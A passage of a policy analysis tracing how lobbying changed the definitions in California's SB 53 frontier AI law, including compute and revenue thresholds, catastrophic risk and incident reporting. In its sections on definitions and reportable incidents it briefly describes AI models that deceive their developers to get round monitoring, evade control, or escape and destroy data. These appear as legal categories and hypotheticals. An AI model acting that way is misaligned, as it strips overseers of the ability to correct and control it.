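Software can also understate how much a definition changed. Fan and Yao first used a program that scored how similar two versions of a requirement were. Among the 116 heavily discussed requirements that the agency had edited or modified, the program classed 58 as light edits. Human readers, who asked whether a company would have to behave differently, put only 15 in that class. A person has to read both versions because a change from 10^25 to 10^26, or from "or" to "and", alters few characters in a definition but can release most of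 the companies it covered.

### Comparing the text before and after a request

The most practical way to check a single definition in a single bill is to compare the last version of the bill before a group's dated request with the first version after it. The observer writes down what the group asked for, finds the passage in both versions, and works out who has duties under each.

Bills change for many reasons, so a change that matches a lobbyist's request is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. Suppose legislators revise half of all clauses anyway, as the environmental agency did. If an association complains about 12 clauses, about six of them will change even if legislators ignore its complaints, and some of those changes will match its requests by chance.

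Other people may want the same change as the lobbyists. SB 53 drew on the expert report that followed Newsom's veto of SB 1047. If an association asked in 2025 for something narrower than SB 1047 and got it, the legislators may have been following the report, or writing a bill the governor would sign. But associations had also lobbied for the veto, so they may have influenced the governor's preference. A comparison that starts in 2025 would miss any such influence.

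Universities, start-ups and other industries may also ask for the same exclusion as the large developers, and a non-profit that supports the request may have a grant from one of the companies behind it. Legislators may have put a harsh clause into the first draft to trade it away later. Sometimes a group sends its public letter after it has already won the concession in a private agreement.

Lobbying is easier to identify as the cause of a change when the request was detailed. If an association asks for "a narrower definition" and the definition becomes narrower, the change could have many causes. If it asks for an exclusion of models that only the developer's own staff use, and that exclusion appears three weeks later in nearly the same words, coincidence is much less likely. BSA's letter on SB 53 included no number, so it can't be used to show that BSA supplied any number adopted later.

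Refused requests are as informative as granted ones. If an association obtained two of its fifteen requests, a list of only the two successes would exaggerate its influence. It also helps to look for requests that the industry opposed and others wanted, because a legislature's choice between conflicting requests is better evidence of influence than its agreement to an uncontested one.

### What the public record leaves out

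The comparison depends on documents, and disclosure rules require only some of them. Federal lobbying reports name the chamber or agency that lobbyists contacted but not the person, and they don't have to state which side the client took or what wording it proposed. California requires reports to list spending and the bills concerned, but not to include the proposed text.

California's Legislative Open Records Act gives the public access to many legislative documents, but it exempts correspondence with individual legislators and their staff. Letters in a committee's official file on a bill are open. A lobbyist can therefore usually keep a replacement definition private by emailing it to the office of the bill's author. The available evidence is then the formal letter to the committee, which the group writes knowing that anyone can read it. This may be one reason many public letters contain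 objections but no proposed wording.

Negotiations with a governor can be even harder to follow. New York's governor and legislators settled the final form of the state's frontier AI law in private.

Federal rulemaking has the same gap at its start. Yackee's review describes off-the-record conversations between lobbyists and regulators as common before an agency publishes a draft, and reports survey evidence that this early lobbying can put subjects on the agenda or keep them off it. *Influence by Intimidation* gives evidence that the prospect of a fight with a business can lead regulators to drop a plan before publishing it or withdraw a proposal afterwards. A before-and-after comparison can't detect a plan dropped before publication, because there is no published draft to compare. Similarly, if a legislator dropped a definition of "AI agent" from an unpublished draft after a phone call,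 the published bill would not show the change.

Gaps in the record mostly conceal influence, so a missing letter is poor evidence that nobody lobbied. They can also conceal innocent explanations, such as a staff lawyer noticing a drafting error. An observer who assumes that industry caused an undocumented change makes the same mistake as the readers of Olney's letter.

### A scale of evidence

Observers can rank cases by how much the record rules out. The four levels below rise from a bare match to industry authorship.

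| Level | What the record contains | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Asked for and obtained | a dated request, and a later text that moved the same way | coincidence, the governor, an expert report, other lobbyists |
| 2. Matched in detail | a later text with the group's own number, exclusion or phrase, which no earlier public document contained | an unpublished proposal from somebody else |
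| 3. Credited | a statement by a legislator, official or committee that the change answered the group's objection | whether the statement is complete, and which of several opponents mattered |
| 4. Drafted by the industry and adopted | an industry draft older than the bill, and a law that keeps its definition almost unchanged | whether legislators would have chosen the same definition unaided |

A request can be placed on the scale only if it came before the change. The record should also include requests that were refused and changes that went against the industry, with the same care over dates and wording. Showing that a change harmed the public takes a separate argument at every level of the scale, because even at the fourth, a company might have drafted a sensible definition.

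The same case can reach different levels for different claims. The Assembly committee listed changes that narrowed SB 53 to meet its opponents' concerns, which puts the opposition as a whole at the third level. The committee did not attribute the changes to any particular association, so placing one at that level requires a letter from it that matches a particular change. Workday, which makes personnel software, offered legislators a model bill on automated decisions. That case could reach the fourth level if the enacted law kept the bill's definitions.

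## "Frontier model" and "large frontier developer" in California

SB 53 classifies developers by training compute and revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or has begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have the heaviest duties. The 10^26 threshold predates the bill. Lawmakers added a revenue threshold in July 2025 and raised it fivefold within two months.

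### Where 10^26 came from

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that told the Commerce Secretary to define which AI models developers had to report to the government. Until the Secretary did so, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) notes that no known model had passed that threshold by the end of 2024. President Trump has since revoked the order.

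Senator Scott Wiener reused the 10^26 figure in SB 1047. A draft from May 2024 also covered any model that developers could expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Its coverage would have widened as training methods improved and smaller runs matched the 2024 standard. The final bill dropped the comparison and added a cost threshold, so it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered some models that a developer made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further for a particular purpose). The fine-tuning had to take at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

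Under SB 1047, a state agency could have revised the threshold for the number of operations from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted at the time. SB 1047 would also have placed duties on auditors and companies that supply computing power, whereas SB 53 covers only developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

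Wiener defended the compute threshold in a letter to Andreessen Horowitz. SecurityWeek quoted him calling it "a clear way to exclude from safety testing requirements many models" that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face told SecurityWeek that the measure was already becoming obsolete.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it set stringent standards for even the most basic uses of a large system. The associations got the veto they had lobbied for, but one of Newsom's objections was, in effect, that the definition was too narrow.

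Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, set out the conclusions of the expert group that Newsom then appointed. They distinguish thresholds based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of the model (such as training compute), the model's test performance, and its impact (such as its number of users). They caution against generic tests of the developer's size, because a small company can build a powerful model, as DeepSeek had done in China, and a size test may catch large companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. If lawmakers use training compute, they think it works best as a first filter that is easy to apply. But they also advise lawmakers to fit the threshold to its purpose, and they accept a limit on staff or revenue as a suitable way to shield start-ups. Both supporters and opponents of SB 53 quoted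 the report.

### How the definition changed in 2025

The July 8, 2025 version of SB 53 defined a "large developer" by compute alone, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. A company that met this threshold had duties covering all its general-purpose models, including small ones, unless its published safety protocol explained why a model posed no material catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could rewrite the definition by regulation, but could not add less wealthy developers, or ones significantly behind the frontier, without a new statute.

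On July 16 the Assembly's privacy committee proposed the first revenue test, and Wiener agreed to it. A large developer would also need more than $100 million in annual revenue, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The committee presented this as an answer to the experts' doubts about compute, which is an odd use of their report because they had also cautioned against measuring the developer.

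The same amendments specified that the count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) confirms that the enacted law kept this rule.

By September 5 lawmakers had rewritten almost every part of the definition.

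| Part | After the July 16 amendments | September 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue test | more than $100 million | more than $500 million, affiliates included |
| Developers above 10^26 but below the revenue test | no duties | basic duties |
| Models covered | all general-purpose models of a large developer, unless its protocol excludes them | only models above 10^26 |
| Who may update the definition | the Attorney General, by regulation | the legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

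The increase to $500 million probably came at the end of August. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, which the outlet corrected on September 5, mentions the increase and dates the latest amendments to "last Friday". That was probably August 29, when the Appropriations Committee approved the bill.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection counted these changes among those that narrowed the bill for its opponents. This is only partly right about who is covered, because the September text gave basic duties to developers with revenue of $100 million or less, all of whom the July amendments had exempted. The September text also counts the revenue of affiliates, so a rich parent company can't avoid the heavier duties by training its model in a subsidiary with no revenue.

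### Four developers under each version

Four invented developers show how much turned on these changes.

- Basalt has $20 billion in revenue and spent $400 million on a training run of 3.2×10^26 operations.
- Flint has $200 million in revenue and spent $150 million on a run of 1.2×10^26.
- Mica has almost no revenue, but investors paid for a $300 million run of 2.4×10^26.
- Quartz has $5 billion in revenue and a model trained with 2×10^25 operations. It used distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The larger model belongs to another company.

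| Version | Basalt | Flint | Mica | Quartz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive order, 2023 | reports | reports | reports | nothing |
| SB 1047, May 2024 draft | full duties | full duties | full duties | full duties if its model should match a 10^26 model of 2024 |
| SB 1047, final | full duties | full duties | full duties | nothing |
| SB 53, July 8 | full duties | full duties | full duties | nothing |
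| SB 53, July 16 amendments | full duties | full duties | nothing | nothing |
| SB 53, September 5 | full duties | basic duties | basic duties | nothing |

The full duties were much heavier in SB 1047, which regulated how developers trained and released models, than in SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. Under the September text, Basalt must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a frontier model, and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Flint and Mica only have to publish a short report with facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. All three must report critical safety incidents and respect the law's whistleblower protections. The committee mentions the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation only in connection with large frontier developers.

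The increase from $100 million to $500 million helped Flint and made no difference to the other three. Basalt gained from a less conspicuous change. Suppose it also sells a small model for phones, trained with 5×10^24 operations. In July, Basalt would have had to cover that model in its safety protocol or explain why it didn't, but in September the model was automatically excluded.

The counting rule matters for a developer near the threshold. If Flint had used 8×10^25 operations in its first run and 4×10^25 in later reinforcement learning, it would still be a frontier developer under SB 53. Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether the executive order counted later training.

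SB 53 counts a company's total revenue, not only what it earns from AI. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post critical of the bill, cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million, including banks, retailers and hospital systems. Such a company becomes a large frontier developer only if it trains a frontier model itself, so the post expects most to license and customise someone else's model. It also objects that a model "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it".

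A reader questioned whether customising a licensed model avoids the law. SB 53 counts the original training run together with any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so a company that fine-tunes a licensed model might have to count the operations its supplier used. The newsletter disagrees because the law covers a person who has used the threshold amount of computing power, not one whose supplier has.

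### Who asked for which change

By the September 11 hearing, Anthropic was the only frontier developer that had registered a position, and it supported the bill. BSA, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association had joined Chamber of Progress in opposing it outright. The Insights Association, which represents market researchers, had taken the same "oppose unless amended" position as CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Microsoft are not on the committee's list, although all four belong to associations that are.

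At the hearing, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked why the large platforms had taken no position. Wiener replied, "I can't speak for them," according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

Anthropic wrote in its letter that the bill would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did, and would create "a level playing field". A company that already publishes its safety policies has to change little to comply with such a law, and may gain if its competitors have to catch up. But Anthropic also praised the exemption for smaller companies, which suggests that it was not trying to keep newcomers out.

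On August 11, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to the governor rather than the committee, asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a parallel framework such as the EU's code of practice, or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have left the definitions unchanged but given the companies they covered a way to avoid the duties. Meta's most visible step was to launch its own super PAC, Meta California, at about the time of the August amendments. Transformer interpreted the PAC's purpose as discouraging AI regulation.

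Lawmakers granted some of the industry's requests about coverage and refused others.

| Request | Who made it, in 2025 | Result on September 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge the model's risk, not the developer's size | CalChamber's coalition, July and September | refused; the size test rose fivefold |
| Define "frontier" model and stop covering every big general-purpose model | CalChamber's coalition, July | partly granted; the new definition uses compute, not capability |
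| Do not let the Attorney General decide alone who is covered | CalChamber's coalition, July | granted |
| State that developers do not answer for models that outsiders modify | CalChamber's coalition, July and September | refused |
| Accept other frameworks as compliance | OpenAI, August | partly granted; the state may recognise federal rules that are at least as strict |
| Set the revenue test at $500 million | nobody on record | adopted |

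The change to the Attorney General's power is the best-documented success for joint lobbying. CalChamber's coalition wrote in July that the Attorney General should not have "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who is subject to the law, and suggested a yearly review by a legislative committee instead. Lawmakers then replaced the power with a yearly report from the Department of Technology. The committee listed this among the changes that answered the opposition, and Chamber of Progress's arguments in the same July analysis did not address the clause. This puts the coalition at the third level of the scale of evidence, where an official source credits the change to the group's objection. The coalition had not proposed a role for the Department of Technology, so the details of the replacement came from someone else.

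Anthropic is the most likely source of the $100 million figure. On July 7 it published a proposal for transparency rules that mentioned this amount, and the committee cited the proposal when it adopted the figure nine days later. The committee did not say that Anthropic had asked for the amendment. The figure stayed in the bill for about six weeks.

No company or association asked for a $500 million threshold in either of the committee's analyses or in the letters they reproduce. CalChamber's coalition wanted no size test. In July, Chamber of Progress objected to a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", which had been in SB 1047 but was not in the version of SB 53 then before the committee.

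Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the September hearing that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and "stakeholders", and Wiener gave a similar account. Transformer heard that opponents were lobbying mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public. A company may well have proposed the number there, but the governor's staff may equally have wanted a law covering fewer companies. Out of Control attributes the exemption to Wiener's need to build a coalition.

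CalChamber's coalition complained that SB 53 spared small developers, which is surprising from groups that usually ask for narrower definitions. One explanation, from the economics of rivals' costs, is that large members lose if smaller competitors escape a burden that they bear. The coalition's July letter mentions "competing viewpoints in industry" and urges lawmakers to avoid "granting competitive advantages", so the members evidently disagreed about something. But a test based on risk could also have exempted the large members' own models. The coalition objected to costs on "performant but responsible" models and named no benchmark that would separate those from dangerous ones. The complaint about small developers was also useful to anyone who simply wanted the bill to fail, because it made the bill look pointless as well as costly.

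Dixon raised the same objection at the hearing and suggested that dangerous developers might have less than $500 million in revenue. Wiener answered that the bill should not place the same obligations on start-ups as on "a Google or a Meta or an OpenAI".

### The dispute over counting operations

The industry's criticism of compute thresholds has independent support. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the steady improvement of training methods as the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on compute. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model with 3.3×10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of California's threshold.

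*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month before the final votes on SB 53, took about 6.6×10^25 operations to train. If the estimate is right and includes everything the statute counts, a new model of that size is not a frontier model in California, and OpenAI would owe no transparency report for it. Under the July text, OpenAI would have owed one if it had trained another model above 10^26. Dropping the smaller models may therefore have mattered more to the largest developers than the revenue threshold, which they all exceed.

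Distillation weakens the threshold further. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer who reuses an existing model can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten. Quartz could buy or copy most of an expensive model's ability and stay far below 10^26 operations.

Developers can also use the computation after training. A reasoning model works through a problem at length, or tries many answers and picks one, each time somebody uses it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it makes repeated attempts and reasons for longer. Pistillo and Villalobos similarly write that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer than is most efficient can usually make up for training with about 100 times less. Ansari found that none of the American executive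 order, the EU's AI Act and the British code of practice attaches a duty to this later computation. SB 53 does not count it either.

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these points but answer that the alternatives are harder to apply. Developers can estimate compute before training a model, but as Bommasani and colleagues note, they learn how it performs in tests only after training, and how many people use it only after release. By then it is too late to impose duties on the training. The experts are also unsure which risk tests lawmakers can trust.

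*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that a compute threshold keeps the burden small, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Epoch AI cites the link between training compute and benchmark scores as evidence that compute remains a useful proxy. Ansari would keep the thresholds as a first screen and add rules for models in use.

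Lawmakers could also change how computation is counted. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators adjust for savings of up to tenfold when a developer has reused another model. Quartz's 2×10^25 operations would then count as up to 2×10^26, which would make it a frontier developer. They propose similar adjustments for heavy computation at run time. These changes would make the threshold fairer but less simple, since a regulator would need to know how Quartz built its model and how much computation the model uses for each answer.

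The number of models above 10^26 is growing. Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, that no model on the market had crossed the threshold when Biden's order introduced it. The first was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The current total is probably in the tens at most, but outsiders have to estimate it because many developers do not publish their training compute.

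A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year, while the models below it also become more capable. Maldonado wants Congress to have a federal centre develop a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. In California, the Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations by January 1, 2027, and may propose different numbers or a different kind of test. A threshold of 10^27 operations would no longer cover Flint, Mica or even Basalt. Covering Quartz would require either a much lower threshold, which would also cover many weaker models, or a measure other than the number of operations Quartz itself used.

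## "Catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" in California

SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds determine which developers have duties under the law. Its definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" determine what those developers must look for and what they must report to the state.

Large frontier developers address catastrophic risk in their published frameworks, in their summaries at each release, and in confidential summaries, normally every three months, about models in internal use. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The law does not require developers to assess dangers that are not catastrophic risks or to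 report accidents that are not critical safety incidents.

According to the copy of the enacted law in an archive of AI legislation, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things in that incident:

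- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

### BSA's letter beside two versions of the bill

In a letter of August 21, 2025, BSA criticised the July 17 version of the bill, which Encode and its allies had endorsed two weeks earlier. One of BSA's objections concerned a model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, which are enough to give anyone who copies them the model. The Assembly amended the bill on the floor on September 5.

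| What BSA objected to | July 17 | September 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| regulating large general-purpose models instead of risky uses | compute threshold of 10^26 | same threshold; smaller models drop out |
| a detailed public safety protocol, which attackers could exploit | ten detailed items | ten more general items, still public |
| harm to which a model "materially contribute[s]" | included | kept |
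| "assist in" a cyberattack | "conduct or assist in" | the model itself must carry out the attack |
| "evade" the control of the developer or user | included | kept |
| "dangerous capability", as too vague | a separate term | folded into "catastrophic risk" |
| outside audits | yearly from 2030 | removed |
| reporting any unauthorised access to weights | always required | required only if death or bodily injury results |
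| unclear meaning of "harm" from a catastrophic risk | included | unchanged |
| a 15-day deadline that runs from "discovery" | 15 days | 15 days, but developers may amend a report |

By this count, lawmakers accepted four of BSA's ten objections, partly accepted two and rejected four, though another reader might divide the letter into objections differently.

Lawmakers sometimes conceded more than BSA's argument required. BSA's example of a pointless report was one about an employee who gains access to weights through a clerical error and changes nothing. An exception for harmless accidents would have covered that case. Under the September text, developers also need not report a foreign intelligence service's theft of the entire model until the theft leads to an injury.

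Lawmakers deleted assistance from the clause on cyberattacks. They could have made a milder change by counting only "expert-level" assistance, as the clause on weapons does.

The audits had been in the bill for only about seven weeks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added them in July, comparing developers that assess themselves with students who grade their own exams. The committee delayed the audits until 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow, but BSA doubted that four years would be enough. Under the September text, a large developer only has to describe how it uses outside assessors.

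### The death threshold

Lawmakers also widened the definition. On July 8 the bill set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The committee's July 16 amendments halved that number to 50, where it remains in the law. Comparing the July 17 and September 5 texts would miss this change because it came earlier.

Nobody on record asked for the number to be halved from 100 to 50. The committee's summary of its amendments covers the revenue test, the audits and the penalties but not this change, which appears only in the marked-up text. CalChamber's coalition had called the definition too broad when the figure was still 100. BSA quoted the new figure without objecting.

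The same amendments added murder and assault to the list of crimes and removed the catch-all "serious or violent felony", which had covered offences such as arson. This made that part of the definition narrower and clearer five weeks before BSA wrote.

### What developers no longer have to report

The definition of a critical safety incident changed more than that of catastrophic risk.

| Event | July 17 | September 5 |
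| --- | --- | --- |
| somebody gains unauthorised access to the weights, alters them or steals them | report | report only if death or bodily injury results |
| a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm | report | report |
| the developer loses control of a model | report if it causes death, injury or property damage | report only if it causes death or injury |
| a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test | report | report only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
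| a model first reaches a danger threshold that the developer set | report | no report |

Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and destroys $400 million in business records without hurting anyone. The July text would have required the developer to report the incident within 15 days, but the September text doesn't require a report. If the damage exceeded $1 billion, both texts would require a report because the damage would count as harm from a catastrophic risk.

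Deception by a model is the only category of incident that developers must still report before anybody is hurt. But the developer has to judge whether the deception shows a materially higher risk, so it has some discretion over whether to report the events that would embarrass it most.

Folding "dangerous capability" into "catastrophic risk" removed a reporting duty. The July version required a developer to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and to tell the Attorney General when a model first crossed one, even if safeguards kept the model from doing any damage. Large developers still have to set thresholds, but they no longer have to report when a model crosses one. The result may still appear later in a release or quarterly summary.

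### A person who clicks "approve"

The July text covered crimes that a model committed "with limited human intervention". The September text requires "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and it also applies this condition to cyberattacks, for which the July text had no autonomy condition.

Suppose a gang uses a frontier model to attack a hospital network, and 60 patients die. The model finds the weak points, writes the malicious code and proposes each step. A gang member watches the screen and clicks "approve" before each step runs.

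The July text covers this attack whatever the gang member does, because the model conducted a cyberattack or at least assisted in one. If the gang had instead used the model to steal $2 billion by fraud, the autonomy condition would have applied. The state could have argued, with a good chance of success, that clicking "approve" is only limited intervention.

Under the September text, an attack falls outside the definition if a human provides meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision, so whether the 60 deaths count depends on how closely the gang member oversees the model. If he reads each step, rejects some and changes the target, his oversight is meaningful and the deaths don't count. If he approves 300 steps an hour without reading them, a court could find that nobody meaningfully oversaw the model, and the deaths would count. The wording does not require the human to be trying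 to prevent harm, so a criminal who oversees the model carefully is more likely to keep the attack outside the definition.

If the attack falls outside the definition, the developer had no duty to assess this danger beforehand and has no duty to report the deaths. The clause on loss of control does not cover the attack either, because the model did what its user wanted. The definition would cover the attack if the gang had used the model's expert help to make nerve gas, because the clause on weapons has no autonomy condition.

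At the September 11 hearing, Wiener named models that "make it easier to shut down the banking system" among the dangers behind the bill, according to CalMatters' transcript. The cases the new wording leaves out are mostly those in which a model makes an attack easier for a person.

Both parts of the new phrase have precedents in earlier bills. SB 1047 used "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and the frontier AI bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used "no meaningful human intervention". California's drafters apparently combined SB 1047's longer list with the New York bill's stricter wording. CalChamber's coalition had complained about "limited human intervention" in July but offered no replacement. BSA quoted the phrase without criticising it.

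### Who narrowed the definitions

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), lawmakers narrowed the definitions, added exclusions, dropped the audits and shortened the list of reportable incidents, among other changes, for the bill's opponents. The California Legislature (2025) listed the same changes for the whole Assembly before its vote but did not say that they were made for opponents.

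BSA's own contribution is harder to establish, because other groups had already asked for most of what it won. In a July 12 letter, CalChamber's coalition objected to the words "assist in a cyberattack" and asked lawmakers to unify three overlapping terms, including "dangerous capability". On August 12, nine days before BSA's letter, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2025) complained to Newsom about the audits and a "vague and overly broad definition of catastrophic risk". It also criticised measuring compute by cost, which SB 53 did not do. Chamber of Progress had made the same mistake in July, so both groups were probably reusing arguments from the fight over SB 1047.

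BSA's best claim to influence is the clause on access to weights. Lawmakers narrowed that clause, and no other opposition letter in the committee's two analyses mentions it. But BSA did not suggest the words "death or bodily injury". The clause on loss of control already contained nearly the same words, so a drafter may have copied them from there.

CalChamber's coalition has a stronger case on the exclusions. In July it listed six things that the definition of catastrophic risk should leave out. Three of them are now exclusions:

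- information that is publicly available in similar form elsewhere;
- harm to which the model did not materially contribute;
- lawful activity of the federal government (the letter's phrase was "federation operation", presumably a slip).

Lawmakers refused to leave out blackmail and theft by deception, and they kept cyberattacks in a narrower form. The match with the coalition's letter is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because SB 1047 had already excluded public information and non-material contributions, and Wiener's staff could have copied both from that earlier bill. The exclusion for federal activity is better evidence, because SB 1047 had no equivalent.

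The coalition also objected that the bill counted the combined harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as the harm from a single incident. The September text counts only harm from a single incident. If one group used a model in six separate attacks and killed ten people in each, the July text could have counted all 60 deaths together, but the enacted law counts each attack separately, so none would reach the threshold.

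The September text also excludes losses in a company's share value from property damage, so an AI accident that cut a company's market value by $2 billion would not be catastrophic for that reason alone. No opponent requested this exclusion in the published letters, and it is unclear who proposed it.

Wiener told the hearing that the governor's office also had a part in the floor amendments, and after the 2024 veto he had good reason to accept what Newsom's staff wanted. The advice of the governor's expert group does not explain the removal of the audits. The committee noted in September that the audits had matched the experts' emphasis on independent evaluation, so removing them took the bill further from the report it was supposed to implement. Whoever asked for their removal had some other reason, such as cost or the objections of developers. CTA had written to the governor directly, so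 he may have passed on what the industry associations wanted.

The timing of the changes does not show which of these accounts is right. The bill changed in at least two steps after BSA's letter. The California Legislature analysed an intermediate version, dated September 2, that already had the $500 million revenue test, and everyone who wanted a narrower bill had asked for one by then.

Most likely, the associations' objections, repeated to several offices over the summer, determined which clauses were in dispute, and Wiener and the governor's staff settled the wording. If BSA had never written, California would probably have much the same definitions, except perhaps for the clause on weights. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) likewise describes a law that was weaker after lobbying by the technology industry as a whole. The Office of Senate Floor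 Analyses (2025) still listed BSA as an opponent on September 9, four days after the Assembly published the narrower text.

### Better drafting or lost warnings

There are good reasons for much of the narrowing. Read broadly, "assists" would cover a spelling checker or search engine that a hacker used to write a convincing fake email. The governor's expert group had advised lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what people already accept from earlier technology, and the exclusion of public information applies that advice. Developers also need definitions they can use within days. An engineer who discovers a problem has to decide whether the 15-day period has begun, and a clause that requires a concrete consequence, such as death or injury, is easier to apply than one that covers any unauthorised access.

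BSA warned that vague triggers would lead to "over-notification". The Office of Emergency Services has to review every report developers file, and a small staff could miss a serious incident among hundreds of reports of clerical errors. The political argument for narrow definitions is that the governor vetoed the broader SB 1047, and a narrower law that takes effect will at least require some reports.

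The case against the September text is that reporting is most useful before anyone has died. The expert report that the committee quoted in July praised monitoring in other fields partly because it produces reports of "near misses". The enacted law does not require developers to report most near misses involving weights or loss of control. For example, a thief can keep a copy of stolen weights for a year and use it somewhere the developer cannot see. The duty to report would then arise only after an injury, which the developer might never connect to the theft, and the state would get no warning during the months when it could help.

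The July committee also had a specific reason for wanting to know when models cross danger thresholds. It quoted Google's statement that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for help with cyberattacks. Google had published that voluntarily, and the committee's amendment would have made such notices mandatory.

Narrower definitions also affect which whistleblowers are protected. The law protects employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and mainly when they report a danger that results from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who guards model weights might therefore have to argue that a theft could lead to deaths to be sure of protection. Lawmakers removed contractors from the protections. CalChamber's coalition had objected to calling contractors employees but had suggested a different term that would still have protected them. *California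 AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that these late amendments also weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener called this a mistake. Pho compared the law with SB 1047, not with the July version of SB 53, so the case does not prove that the September amendments caused the gap. If the hack damaged property but injured nobody, the law could have covered it had the words about property damage not been deleted.

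The critics have the stronger case on model weights and loss of control, because lawmakers could have excluded trivial events without requiring an injury. The industry was right that "assist in" was too broad, although a law limited to "expert-level" assistance would still have covered the gang at the hospital.

In August 2026, OpenAI urged California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A year earlier, BSA had listed OpenAI as a member in the letter against the bill. In November, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in carrying out the law to matter for AI governance well beyond the state (*Trust but Verify*, Carnegie Endowment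 for International Peace).

The Department of Technology's yearly review may not help with these two definitions, because the statute requires it to recommend updates to "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" but does not mention "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident". Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly totals of the incidents it has reviewed. A low total could mean that little went wrong, or that most of what went wrong did not meet the definition.

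## How California's definitions spread to New York, Illinois and Congress

Within ten months of California's final vote on SB 53, New York and Illinois had enacted its definitions of "frontier model", "large frontier developer" and "catastrophic risk" almost word for word. A bill now before Congress uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. New York's legislature had already passed a frontier AI law with its own definitions, but the governor got them replaced.

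### New York before and after

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025, three months before California's SB 53. *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) defines two kinds of frontier model. The first is a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The second is a model made by "applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" at a cost above $5 million.

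Only a "large developer" had duties under this text. The term covered anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models, regardless of revenue. Developers had to calculate the cost of their final training run using the average published US price of cloud computing, so a company with its own cheap chips could not claim a lower figure.

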